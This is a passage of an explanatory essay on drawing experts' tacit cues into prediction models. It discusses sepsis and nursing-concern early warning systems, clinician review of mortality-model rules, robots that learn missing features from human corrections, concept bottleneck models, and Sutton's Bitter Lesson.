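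Two doctors and four cases are enough to expose obviously nonsensical signals, but not to show that the signals are reliable. The approach comes closer than the other tests to naming a cue, because it produces a description that someone can read and check. However, it can describe a cue only if the cue has left some trace in the data, such as a remark in a radiologist's report; otherwise, the cue still has to come from the expert.

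### From a test result to an interview

A positive result helps interviewers choose which cases to ask experts about. In the bleeding study, the most promising cases are the 42 pairs in which the doctors treated two apparently identical patients differently and were right about both. An interviewer could ask the doctors what worried them about the patient they kept in hospital and whether the other patient lacked it. The 2 pairs that the doctors got the wrong way round are also worth including, because a cue that appears in those pairs too is less convincing.

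The doctors will have forgotten patients they saw years ago, and it takes 30 days to learn whether a decision was right. A hospital could instead ask doctors to write a short note whenever they depart from the score's recommendation, before they know the outcome. Hindsight then couldn't affect the notes, and the later test would show which ones deserved a full interview.

When all eight algorithms reported a collapsed lung but radiologists disagreed, the interviewer could ask the radiologists to circle what on the X-ray made them think the lung was normal. Biederman and Shiffrar similarly asked Carlson to circle the part of each chick that mattered. Asking about the patient's manner or medicines would be pointless, because these radiologists never met the patients.

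Once an interview suggests a cue, the hospital can start recording it and repeat the matching test with it as an extra input. Suppose the doctors mention blood thinners. If their decisions no longer predict outcomes among patients who also match on blood thinners, the drugs, or something closely related to them, may account for what the doctors knew. If they still do, there is another cue to find. The hospital would need enough new patients, because each extra input makes matches harder to find, and the doctors' advantage could seem to disappear just because few pairs were left.

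A negative result is also weak evidence that experts don't use rare facts like the broken leg, because so few cases involve them. If a doctor spotted one such exception among 1,000 matched pairs, only one pair would be informative, and the test couldn't distinguish that from luck. An interview about a memorable incident is more likely to reveal such a fact.

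## Hospital prediction systems in use

A doctor who suspects that a patient is seriously ill usually does something that appears in the hospital's records, such as ordering a blood test. A model trained on those records can learn that patients with such orders tend to do badly, even if nobody recorded what worried the doctor. Its predictions then draw on the doctor's tacit judgment without anyone interviewing the doctor. This makes them more accurate, but a prediction based on a doctor's suspicion may be useless to that doctor.

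### Blood tests at four in the morning

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied how much the timing of a laboratory test reveals. They predicted which of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006 would be alive three years later. For 233 of 272 kinds of test, simply having the test ordered was associated with survival, after adjusting for age, sex and race.

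An abnormal white blood cell count can be a sign of infection or leukaemia, but patients with normal counts sometimes did worse than patients with abnormal ones.

| When the patient had the test | Result | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 am | Normal | 85.4% |
| 4 pm | Abnormally low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm | Abnormally high | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the previous test | Normal | 78.9% |
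| At least a year after the previous test | Abnormally low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the previous test | Abnormally high | 95.3% |

Doctors rarely order a blood count in the middle of the night, or repeat one within a day, unless they think the patient is sick. Patients tested at 4 am are also more likely to be staying in hospital, but this explained only part of the difference.

Either the timing or the result improved predictions for 174 kinds of test, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%). Each model used only one kind of test, so the study doesn't show that timing would predict better than a full set of results. Doctors also don't always order a test because they are worried. For 22 kinds of test, including cholesterol tests, patients who had the test were more likely to survive, probably because doctors order these at routine check-ups.

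In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) went further and left out all test results. They trained models on demographic details, information available at admission and first-day charges from 42.9 million hospital stays. The charges showed, for example, that a patient had had a troponin test, which doctors use to check for a heart attack, but not the result.

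The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome higher than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Their models reached 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. Published models that used full medical records had reached 0.95, 0.86 and 0.77.

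With an AUC of 0.89, the model ranks 11% of pairs wrongly, compared with 5% for the full-record model, though Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues consider these results close. Demographic and admission details also accounted for most of the accuracy, so clinicians' judgment on the first day doesn't explain all of it. The study does show that a hospital can't infer from a high AUC that a model has learned much about patients' bodies.

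A model that relies on orders can also mislead the doctor who placed them. If a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and a normal result rules it out, the model may still report a high risk because the test was ordered. A doctor who takes this as independent evidence is in effect treating their own earlier suspicion as a second opinion.

### Predicting sepsis before doctors act

One test of this problem involved the Epic sepsis model, which the medical records company Epic supplies to many American hospitals. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the model's scores for 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Patients developed sepsis in 4.9% of those stays.

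The researchers first counted every score up to discharge, then only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, and finally only scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Any of these orders may indicate that staff suspected sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
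| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of patients flagged at random would also have had sepsis. By this measure, the model did not help find patients whom staff did not yet suspect of having it. The model used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis probably came from doctors having already started treatment.

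Reliance on doctors' judgment doesn't explain the whole decline. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they counted only the scores it gave before the first relevant order. Early in a stay, there is less information, and the patient may not yet be very ill.

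The scoring method may have lowered the Epic figure further, because the researchers used each patient's highest score in the period. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while the others stayed a median of 86 hours and so probably had more chances to receive a high score. This could help explain why the AUC was slightly below 0.5.

Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said in a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review that her team suspected some of the model's data encoded clinicians' suspicions, "perhaps unintentionally". Epic replied that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and reported benefits for patients. Both could be right, because an alert might speed up treatment even if a doctor has already ordered a blood culture, for example by bringing the case to a senior colleague's attention. But Kamran and colleagues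 cite one study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis received antibiotics no sooner when the hospital used the model.

The definition of sepsis used in training can make a model more likely to rely on doctors' judgment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many models are trained to predict. These models can therefore learn from several hours of orders by doctors who are already treating the patient for sepsis.

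The Michigan scores date from 2018 to 2020, so they may not reflect the software hospitals use now. An evaluation published in 2022 was more encouraging about TREWS, a different system that uses machine learning to detect sepsis. According to Scientific American, staff at five sites affiliated with Johns Hopkins Medicine used TREWS in more than 760,000 encounters during the two-year study, and the results suggest that it led to earlier diagnosis and fewer deaths. These results are better evidence of usefulness than an AUC, but they don't show how much TREWS depends on clinicians' earlier actions.

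Some developers now measure how much their models rely on clinicians' decisions to order tests. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports control analyses that estimate how much the pattern of testing contributed to its model's predictions. A hospital could ask any supplier for such an analysis, along with the model's accuracy before the first relevant order.

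### Nurses' charting as a sign of worry

The judgment a model takes from clinicians can be valuable if it reaches someone who doesn't already have it. A nurse may be worried about a patient for hours before a doctor learns of it. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, nurses record concerns throughout the electronic record, but colleagues rarely look at these entries. With paper charts, a nurse could circle a worrying value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front.

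The CONCERN early warning system tries to restore that kind of signal. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system counts actions in the past 12 hours of a patient's record that may show a nurse is worried. These include taking vital signs more often, adding comments to them, writing more notes, giving medicines prescribed for use only when needed, and withholding a scheduled dose. The system also uses the timing of these actions and the content of the notes. A logistic regression, which is a weighted sum converted into a probability, combines these signs into a score. Staff see a green, yellow or red circle beside the patient's name, updated every hour.

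In tests on past records, CONCERN was about as accurate as the Modified Early Warning Score, which gives points for abnormal vital signs, but detected deterioration 42 hours earlier. Rossetti and colleagues expected the yellow circle to be the most useful, because staff usually already know that a patient with a red circle is in trouble.

The researchers then ran a year-long trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems either to display the score or to provide usual care. Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025) reports groups of 33,024 and 27,869 hospital encounters. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in the units with the score and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

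| Outcome | Units with CONCERN compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Risk of death in hospital | 35.6% lower |
| Length of stay | 11.2% shorter |
| Risk of sepsis | 7.5% lower |
| Risk of unplanned transfer to intensive care | 24.9% higher |

The reduction in deaths is large for a system that shows staff a coloured circle they are free to ignore. Liu's review of the trial reports a 95% confidence interval of a 22% to 47% reduction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the trial randomised 74 units rather than 60,893 separate encounters, and differences between units are harder to balance with so few. The reduction is somewhat smaller than the raw death rates imply, probably because the researchers adjusted for such differences.

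The rise in transfers is harder to interpret, because the 2021 plan listed unplanned transfers among the bad outcomes that CONCERN should reduce. If doctors moved patients to intensive care sooner because of the score, the extra transfers may be how the score saved lives. A hospital without spare intensive care beds might then benefit less.

The trial compared CONCERN with usual care, so it can't show that nurses' worry made the difference. An equally visible circle based on vital signs might also have saved lives. To test this, researchers would need a third group of units with that kind of circle.

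CONCERN also doesn't identify the cue that worried the nurse. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* mentions pallor and small changes in mental status as signs that nurses notice. CONCERN can respond to a pale patient without measuring skin colour, but only after a nurse has noticed the pallor and acted on it.

The charting patterns that CONCERN uses are only loosely linked to nurses' concern about a patient. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher who didn't take part in the trial, says charting habits vary between units and between nurses in the same unit. A nurse on a hectic shift may enter vital signs long after taking them. An anxious relative, a care assistant or a medical student can also prompt extra charting. A hospital that installs CONCERN should therefore check its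 accuracy in each unit, because a number of entries that reflects concern on one ward may be routine on another.

### Asking nurses whether they are worried

A hospital can ask nurses how worried they are about a patient. Patient Safety Solutions describes an expanded early warning score, introduced in the Netherlands in 2009, that added urine output and the nurse's level of concern to the usual vital signs. Researchers tested it on general and trauma surgery wards.

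The overall accuracy of a score that includes the nurse's worry doesn't show how much the worry contributes. Most of that accuracy may come from the vital signs, and the Dutch score added urine output at the same time as worry. Researchers would have to test whether the worry rating adds information among patients with the same vital signs. CONCERN's 42-hour lead suggests that nurses' behaviour contains early information that vital signs lack, but comparing two separate scores doesn't show how much better they would predict together.

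If nurses rate every patient on every shift, the hospital can count false alarms, which it can't do from interviews about memorable cases. The ratings also depend less on charting habits. But a busy nurse may tick "not worried" without thinking, and a nurse who has just seen a computer's risk score may copy it, so the hospital should ask for the rating before it displays the score.

Different nurses may also mean different things by the same rating. *Using a Sociotechnical Model to Understand Challenges with Sepsis Recognition* describes interviews with 31 clinicians in a neonatal intensive care unit, 11 of them nurses. The clinicians said that experienced nurses could often explain their concerns in detail, but sometimes had only a "gut feeling", which colleagues generally trusted. Newer nurses ranged from worrying about every change to missing important signs. A model could allow for this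 by taking the nurse's experience as another input, if it had enough ratings from both groups.

### What interviews changed in a neonatal model

The 31 interviews were part of a project at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, whose researchers had already developed a machine learning model for infant sepsis and wanted to design a decision aid that clinicians would use. Every participant said that each infant has its own normal vital signs, and that recognising sepsis depends on noticing departures from them. Participants also described cases in which staff recognised sepsis late because a nurse hesitated to raise a vague concern or bypass a superior.

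These interviews led to four profiles of typical users and three scenarios for designing and testing the decision aid. They also revealed problems that better predictions alone wouldn't solve. For example, if a nurse notices that an infant is lethargic but nobody acts on it, the hospital needs a better way to pass the concern on.

The team later used what clinicians had told it to choose inputs for new models (Cao, Masino and colleagues, 2025, *Aligning prediction models with clinical information needs*). It started with the features that clinicians and nurses considered important and kept the 28 that hospitals routinely record, including vital signs, catheters, chronic conditions, and nurses' records of lethargy and poor circulation. For several vital signs, the models also received the difference between the current value and the infant's average over the previous 24 hours. This matches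 what the clinicians said about individual baselines, but the team's earlier model had already used such differences.

The interviews therefore affected more than the display, but they led to no new measurements at the cotside. A cue such as "sick eyes", which neonatal nurses named in the 1990s, would not have met the requirement that hospitals routinely record it. Clinicians had a broader influence on CONCERN. Experts helped its developers choose which nursing actions to count, and focus groups favoured a model they could understand and a display that didn't interrupt their work.

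Cao and colleagues also tried to copy the way clinicians reason. They built a system with two models. The first estimated whether an infant might become infected, using all 28 features from 12 hours before doctors suspected sepsis. The second estimated whether the infant was currently infected, using the 14 features that staff updated often. For comparison, they trained a single model on all 28 features from the time doctors suspected sepsis. They tested both systems on data from one hour before that time.

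| | Two-stage system | Single model |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases detected | 72% | 77% |
| Cases without sepsis correctly cleared | 84% | 83% |

The single model detected five more cases in every 100 with almost the same rate of false alarms. Both systems used the same 28 features, so the result counts against dividing the decision into the clinicians' two steps, at least as the team did it, and not against the clinicians' cues. The single model could learn how a chronic condition changes the meaning of a fast heartbeat, but the second stage of the two-step system received no information about chronic conditions. Dawes had likewise found that experts are better at choosing information than at combining it.

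Neither system would be as reliable on a ward as these figures suggest, because the researchers used equal numbers of cases with and without sepsis. If infants had sepsis in 100 of 10,000 assessments, the single model would flag 77 of those, but also 1,683 of the other 9,900. Only about 4% of its alerts would be correct.

Cao and colleagues took some precautions to keep their model from relying on clinicians' suspicions. They excluded laboratory results because ordering habits vary between hospitals and over time, and they matched the comparison cases to the sepsis cases by time of day. But they kept the nurses' observations. If a nurse records that an infant is lethargic and a doctor orders tests an hour later, the model may flag the infant an hour before the doctor acts, but still after the nurse has noticed a symptom.

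One successful approach uses information that staff can't easily see. Cao and colleagues cite evidence that a prediction rule based on heart rate characteristics measured by bedside monitors reduced deaths among infants with very low birth weight. The rule's inputs depend more on the infant's heart than on what staff choose to record.

### If nurses come to rely on the alert

A system that bases its predictions on nurses' behaviour may change that behaviour. A nurse who would normally check an uneasy patient at 2 am might skip the check because the patient's circle is green. CONCERN would have less evidence of worry, so the circle would stay green. Rossetti and colleagues acknowledge that staff might overlook patients with green circles, and they planned to train staff to treat the score as an aid rather than a final judgement.

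Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are about to deteriorate. Nurses make an extra night check on 12 of them and on 48 of the other 980, so 20% of the patients who get an extra check will deteriorate. If nurses come to rely on the alert and make half as many extra checks in both groups, the figure is still 20% (6 of 30), but 14 deteriorating patients now get no extra check, up from 8. A hospital that monitored only how often its alerts were correct would not notice the problem.

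The signal can also weaken because nurses chart more. If a yellow circle leads them to make extra checks on patients who are well, those checks may keep the circle yellow. In the example, if nurses still make extra checks on 12 of the deteriorating patients but also on 188 of the others, only 6% of the patients who get extra checks will deteriorate. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warn more generally that a model can change how clinicians act, so that new data no longer resemble the data the model learned from.

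Other changes could have the same effect even if no one relies on the alert. Rossetti chairs 25x5, an initiative of the medical informatics association AMIA to reduce the burden of clinical documentation. Cutting optional comments could remove some of the data CONCERN uses. Monitors that record vital signs automatically every few minutes would make the number of readings useless as a sign of a nurse's worry.

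It is unclear whether nurses have begun to chart less because of CONCERN. Columbia's account of the trial and the summaries by Patient Safety Solutions and NEJM Journal Watch include patient outcomes but no figures on changes in charting. The lower death rate suggests that nurses' charting patterns were still useful for prediction during the trial, but a year may be too short for habits to change, especially while nurses know that researchers are studying the system.

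Under the trial's 2021 plan, CONCERN would also run silently in the comparison units, calculating scores without showing them to staff. Researchers could then test whether seeing the score changes how often nurses chart, by comparing similar patients in the two groups of units and checking whether the gap grew over the year. They could also compare how well the score predicted deterioration in each group, although treatment that prevented deterioration would make the displayed score look less accurate. A hospital that uses CONCERN everywhere has no comparison units, so it would need to hide the score on a few wards or ask nurses for a separate worry rating before they see the score.

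## Experiments that add experts' features to a model

CONCERN and the sepsis models drew clinicians' judgment from records that staff already kept. Researchers can also ask people directly what a model gets wrong or leaves out, then change the model and measure whether it improves. They have tried this in studies of intensive care patients, robot arms and image classifiers.

### Clinicians checking a model's rules

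Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, began with a model that predicted which intensive care patients would die in hospital. Its data covered 24,508 cases from a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008, with 17 inputs such as age, heart rate and blood test results.

The researchers first turned the model into rules that a clinician could read. They fitted many small decision trees and treated each path through a tree as a rule. For example, a rule might pick out patients over 75 with a systolic blood pressure below 80 and a score below 10 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. They then used a regression that sets most weights to zero to reduce about 2,000 rules to 126.

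Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco rated the risk of death for the patients picked out by each rule, on a five-point scale from much lower than average to much higher. They didn't see the actual death rates. Rating all 126 rules took them 41 minutes on average, far less than reviewing thousands of patients would have taken.

The researchers then ranked the rules by the clinicians' average rating and again by the actual death rate, and investigated the rules whose two ranks differed most. The rankings mostly agreed, but one rule's ranks were 49 places apart.

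Some of the largest gaps came from faults in the data. The two faults found both involved intubation, the placing of a breathing tube in a patient's windpipe. Staff couldn't assess how responsive intubated patients were, so the database listed them with the lowest possible coma score. Clinicians expected many deaths among patients with low scores, but most of those patients had low scores only because they were intubated.

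The other fault concerned a measure of how well oxygen passes into the blood, for which a high value is normally a good sign. The measure was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average. About 6% of patients with a missing value were intubated, compared with 60% of those with a real measurement. A value just above the average had to be a real measurement, so the patient was probably intubated. The model treated these healthy-looking values as a sign of danger, and the clinicians disagreed.

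| Patients | Died if intubated | Died if not intubated |
|---|---|---|
| Very low recorded coma score | 19% | 28% |
| High oxygen value | 13% | 4.6% |

About 1,600 new papers a year were using this database, and according to Gennatas and colleagues, how it coded coma scores had been largely ignored in the literature. The clinicians only rated risks and didn't name either fault. The researchers worked out the explanation, much as Biederman and Shiffrar used the parts that Carlson circled to work out how the chicks differed.

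In other cases, the clinicians were probably wrong. They overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients in otherwise fairly good condition, and underestimated the danger of high urea and bilirubin, which can indicate kidney and liver trouble. A gap between the rankings is therefore a good reason to investigate a rule, but not enough to justify deleting it.

### Better predictions only when conditions change

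Gennatas and colleagues nevertheless tested what happens if the model trusts the clinicians. In the simplest version, they deleted the rules with the largest gaps and refitted the model. They also proposed keeping every rule but adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

penalty = λ × Σ (|Δₖ| / sₖ) × |cₖ|

Here Δₖ is the gap between the two ranks for rule k, sₖ is how much the clinicians' ratings of that rule varied, and cₖ is its weight in the model. The number λ sets how much to trust the clinicians over the data. A rule loses the most weight when the clinicians agree with one another and disagree with the data.

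The researchers tested the models on three sets of records. Deleting rules made predictions worse for patients held back from the original data, as one would expect, since these data had the same faults and the model could exploit them. But deleting the most disputed rules improved predictions for the same patients after the database's managers had recoded some of the inputs, and for new patients treated between 2008 and 2012. Accuracy fell again when the researchers deleted all but the 53 rules with the closest agreement.

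When tested on the recoded data, models limited to the less disputed rules reached their best accuracy after training on about 400 patients, compared with about 800 for models that used every rule. This advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested the models on the newer version of the database.

A hospital that tests a model only on patients held back from training would therefore conclude that the clinicians had made the model worse. Gennatas and colleagues say that choosing how far to trust clinicians requires separate validation data, ideally from another institution. Their own data all came from one hospital, and they used the test results to see which rules were best to delete, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

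The clinicians helped to show which of the model's existing inputs it was misusing, but they didn't give it a new one. An engineer could add intubation as an input, which would let the model treat a low coma score differently when a patient is intubated.

### How a robot can tell that it lacks a feature

A robot can sometimes detect a missing feature from the way people correct it. Suppose a robot arm carries cups to a table, and its designers have programmed it to consider the length of its path and its height above the table. The owner pushes the arm away from a laptop. If the robot treats every correction as being about length or height, it will learn something the owner didn't mean.

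Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate how well its features explain what people do. They treat people as noisily rational, which means that people usually choose movements with a low cost but sometimes make mistakes:

P(movement) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The cost is a weighted sum of the features. The person is equally likely to choose any movement if β is 0, and nearly always chooses the one with the lowest cost if β is large. Engineers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates both β and the weights.

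For example, suppose there are only three possible paths, and the weights on length and height add up to 1.

| Path | Length | Height | Closeness to the laptop (unknown to the robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If the owner moves the arm to path A, the robot can explain this by putting all the weight on length. The costs are then 1, 3 and 3, and with β = 2 the probability of choosing A is

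e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.96

A higher β would make the choice even more probable, so the estimate of β is high.

If the owner chooses path C, no weighting of the robot's existing features makes C the best path, because C always has a cost of 3 and at least one other path always has a lower cost. With β = 2, C's probability is at most 6%. With β = 0, it is 33%, so 0 is the best estimate of β. Once the robot learns closeness to the laptop as a feature, it can put all the weight on that feature, which raises C's probability above 99% with β = 2.

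A real arm can move in far too many ways to list. For a push during a task, the robot instead compares the push with the smallest one that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

β ≈ k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

In this formula, u is the person's push, u* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is how much the person is assumed to dislike effort. With k = 7, λ = 1 and ‖u‖² = 25, a push almost straight down to lower the arm might have ‖u*‖² = 24, which gives β = 3.5. A mostly sideways push that lowers the arm slightly might have ‖u*‖² = 1, which gives β ≈ 0.15, because most of the effort went into something that the robot's features don't describe.

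Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who corrected how high a real robot arm carried a cup or the angle at which it held the cup. In the half of the tasks where the robot lacked the feature being corrected, the robot that estimated β ended up closer to the behaviour people wanted than one with a fixed β, and participants reported fewer unwanted changes. When the robot had the right feature, there was no significant difference. The robot in this study only learned less from corrections that its features couldn't explain, and didn't ask people what was missing.

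A low β is also ambiguous, because someone who pushes the arm carelessly produces the same result as someone who cares about a feature the model lacks. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a poor model of how people behave.

The opposite mistake occurred in another test, where 12 people moved the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, a feature the robot lacked. From one starting position, some of their movements also happened to avoid the laptop, which the robot did have a feature for. The robot inferred with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop. Models with many features are more prone to this mistake, because some combination of features is likely to fit almost any correction. More varied examples would make it less likely.

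### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a robot whose β falls below a set threshold asks the person to teach it a new feature. The person places the arm where the feature is strongest, such as directly above the laptop, and moves it away until the feature no longer matters. A neural network learns to output a number that falls steadily along each of these movements, called feature traces. To give the new feature a weight, the robot then uses the correction that its existing features couldn't explain.

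Traces contain a lot of information because each pair of positions along a trace is a comparison. Traces in the main experiments averaged 39 positions, and 39 positions give 741 pairs. An ordinary demonstration of the whole task shows only that the person preferred the complete movement, and doesn't separate the laptop from everything else.

Twelve people who were new to the method each gave ten traces for three features, using a simulated robot arm because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The features they taught were much closer in accuracy to those taught by the researchers than to random ones. Rewards built with these features were also more accurate than the rewards a standard method learned from expert demonstrations on a real arm.

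But the researchers told the participants which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues say they still need to test features that people know only implicitly, and that someone may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. Their method assumes that a person who corrects the robot knows what was wrong. An experienced nurse who is uneasy about an infant may not know what is wrong, so a low β could show that she is using a cue the model lacks without giving her a way to teach it. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes the method in more detail and tests how well people can teach features after being trained to do so.

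### Results from 2026

Sometimes the robot has the feature, but people's demonstrations don't show how much it matters. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) detects this from how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. If a person always holds a cup upright but carries it past a laptop at distances from 10 to 60 centimetres, the tilt of the cup evidently matters. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot therefore says it is uncertain about the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

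Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The researchers scored the learned rewards by the movements they favoured, on a scale from the worst available movement to the best. Naming the neglected feature raised the score by 0.021 on average. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it showed people what it had learned before asking. Watching the robot make a mistake apparently did not show people what they had left out.

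The improvement is only about 2% of the scale. The participants also knew all four goals beforehand, and the robot always named the right feature, so the study shows that a reminder helps people demonstrate something they already know about. The robot can give such a reminder only if the feature is on its list of candidates. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which examines how a robot should resolve uncertainty about neglected features, also assumes such a list.

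A person can also teach a robot by moving the objects around it. When someone pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop with a cup next to it, the robot can't infer which object the person was worried about. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) keeps the robot's path fixed and lets the person rearrange the scene until the path is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the robot can rule out the cup as the reason for the correction.

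In their simulations, none of the models they tested could distinguish the laptop from the cup using arm movements. When given examples in which the laptop moved, one model learned to avoid the laptop but not the cup. The researchers produced all the examples themselves, so it isn't yet clear whether ordinary users would think of making such edits. The technique resembles the experiment with grey and pink infants, except that here the person making the judgment also chooses what to change. An expert who can't name a cue might still alter a simulated patient until the patient no longer looks ill.

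### Models that predict through named concepts

Engineers can also build experts' cues into the structure of a model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, and then uses only those concepts to predict the outcome. For example, the model might estimate from a photograph of an infant whether the skin is grey and the limbs are limp, and then predict sepsis from those two estimates. If the lighting makes a healthy infant look grey, a nurse can correct that estimate and the model will update its prediction.

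*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reported that concept bottleneck models could be about as accurate as standard ones, and that correcting their concepts made them substantially more accurate. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) applied the idea to a world model that predicts what a scene will look like. When the researchers switched off the concept "moka pot" and switched on "pan", the coffee pots faded from the predicted image and a pan appeared, which is good evidence that the world model was using those concepts.

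*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found, however, that correcting several concepts can increase a model's error, because other information leaks through them. In the sepsis example, the number for "limp" might also carry a hint about which ward the infant is on. If the final prediction depends on that hint, a nurse who replaces the number with a plain "yes" also removes the hint. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that models respond more strongly to corrections when the evidence for each concept is concentrated in the right part of the network. Because a concept can be accurate and still have little influence, an engineer who adds an expert's concept should change its value and check that the prediction moves.

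A more serious problem for tacit cues is that the list may be incomplete. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested this in a synthetic task using pictures of robots and a list of concepts known to lack the shape of the robots' feet. Three of the tested designs could also use information from the image that the listed concepts didn't capture, so in principle they could have made up for the omission. But even with perfect corrections to the listed concepts, none did better than an ordinary neural network. One had encoded the missing concept but made little use of it.

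Automatically generated lists of concepts also did worse in that correcting them sometimes made predictions less accurate. This somewhat supports asking experts which concepts to include, although the task was artificial and the study didn't compare interview methods.

### An attempt in bomb disposal

None of these experiments began with a critical decision interview. *Eliciting Expert Knowledge to Inform Training Design*, a 2019 conference paper by Clewley, Dodd and colleagues, presents a British team's plan to use such interviews to build an AI system for training bomb disposal operators, who have to assess threats under pressure. The system would prompt trainees to reflect on their decisions as experienced operators do.

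They reviewed methods for eliciting expertise, narrowing 2,489 search results to 20 articles, and found no gold standard. They then proposed a procedure in four stages:

1. Study the operating procedures and draw up a list of the main decisions and the thinking behind them.
2. Compare the list with theories from cognitive science.
3. Ask experts to compare routine and unusual incidents, then take them through one difficult incident with critical decision probes.
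4. Have experts think aloud during simulated incidents.

Comparing incidents could fill a gap left by the critical decision method, because the comparison includes routine cases. The interviewers would also sort the experts' answers into the categories from the first stage, with an "other" category for anything that didn't fit. The "other" category is probably the most useful for finding missing cues, since the rest come largely from written procedures.

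The paper contains no interview results or working system, and the team doesn't appear to have published either since. The plan is reasonable, but the paper provides no evidence that a system built this way would assess threats well or improve training.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) raises a more general objection to adding experts' features by hand. He argues that 70 years of AI research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers often build in their own knowledge because it helps in the short term. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and systems that rely on search and learning eventually overtake the hand-built ones. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

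If he is right, an engineer who spends a year interviewing nurses and coding their cues may end up with a worse model than someone who trains a larger one on more records. The sepsis project in Philadelphia offers modest support, because a single model did better than one built to follow the steps in clinicians' reasoning.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied that successful learning systems still depend on human design. For instance, people designed image-recognition networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. Even if he is right, his example mainly supports the value of what network engineers know, rather than the cues that nurses and firefighters use.

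A stronger reply here is that no amount of computation can recover a variable that nobody recorded and that the other data don't imply. A model trained on the inputs X can at best learn P(Y | X), even if the cue Z would add information about Y.

The earlier example of 100 patients with the same 10% risk shows how large the loss can be. A perfect model that can't distinguish between them has an average squared error of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, however many patients it learns from. The nurse's worry split them into 20 at 40% risk and 80 at 2.5%, so with her worry as an input, the error could fall to

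0.2 × (0.4 × 0.6) + 0.8 × (0.025 × 0.975) ≈ 0.068

This reply works only if both conditions hold. Gennatas and colleagues' original data had no field for intubation, but in the newer database they predicted it from the other inputs with 97% accuracy. Their other figures suggest that guessing "not intubated" for everyone would have been right only about 70% of the time. A large enough model would therefore have learned most of the information in an intubation field without help from clinicians.

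But the original model inferred intubation partly from how the database handled missing values and coma scores, and recoding could break that link. Sutton could answer that a model trained on records from hundreds of hospitals would learn not to depend on any one way of coding the same facts. That seems likely, so expert checks are probably most useful to a team with data from only one or two sites.

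Sutton's argument is strongest where the records contain the cue, there are many examples, and future cases resemble past ones. Scale can also help with rare facts that someone has written down. A language model given a note about a professor's broken leg can predict that he will stay at home without other examples of injured professors.

More computation helps much less when the information isn't available in time. Drury and Smith (2024) point out in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks, Elicitation and Data Embedding for Secure Environments* that much of the relevant data about a serious crime comes to light only after the incident ends or the police intervene. During the incident, an experienced officer's reading of it may be one of the few sources available.

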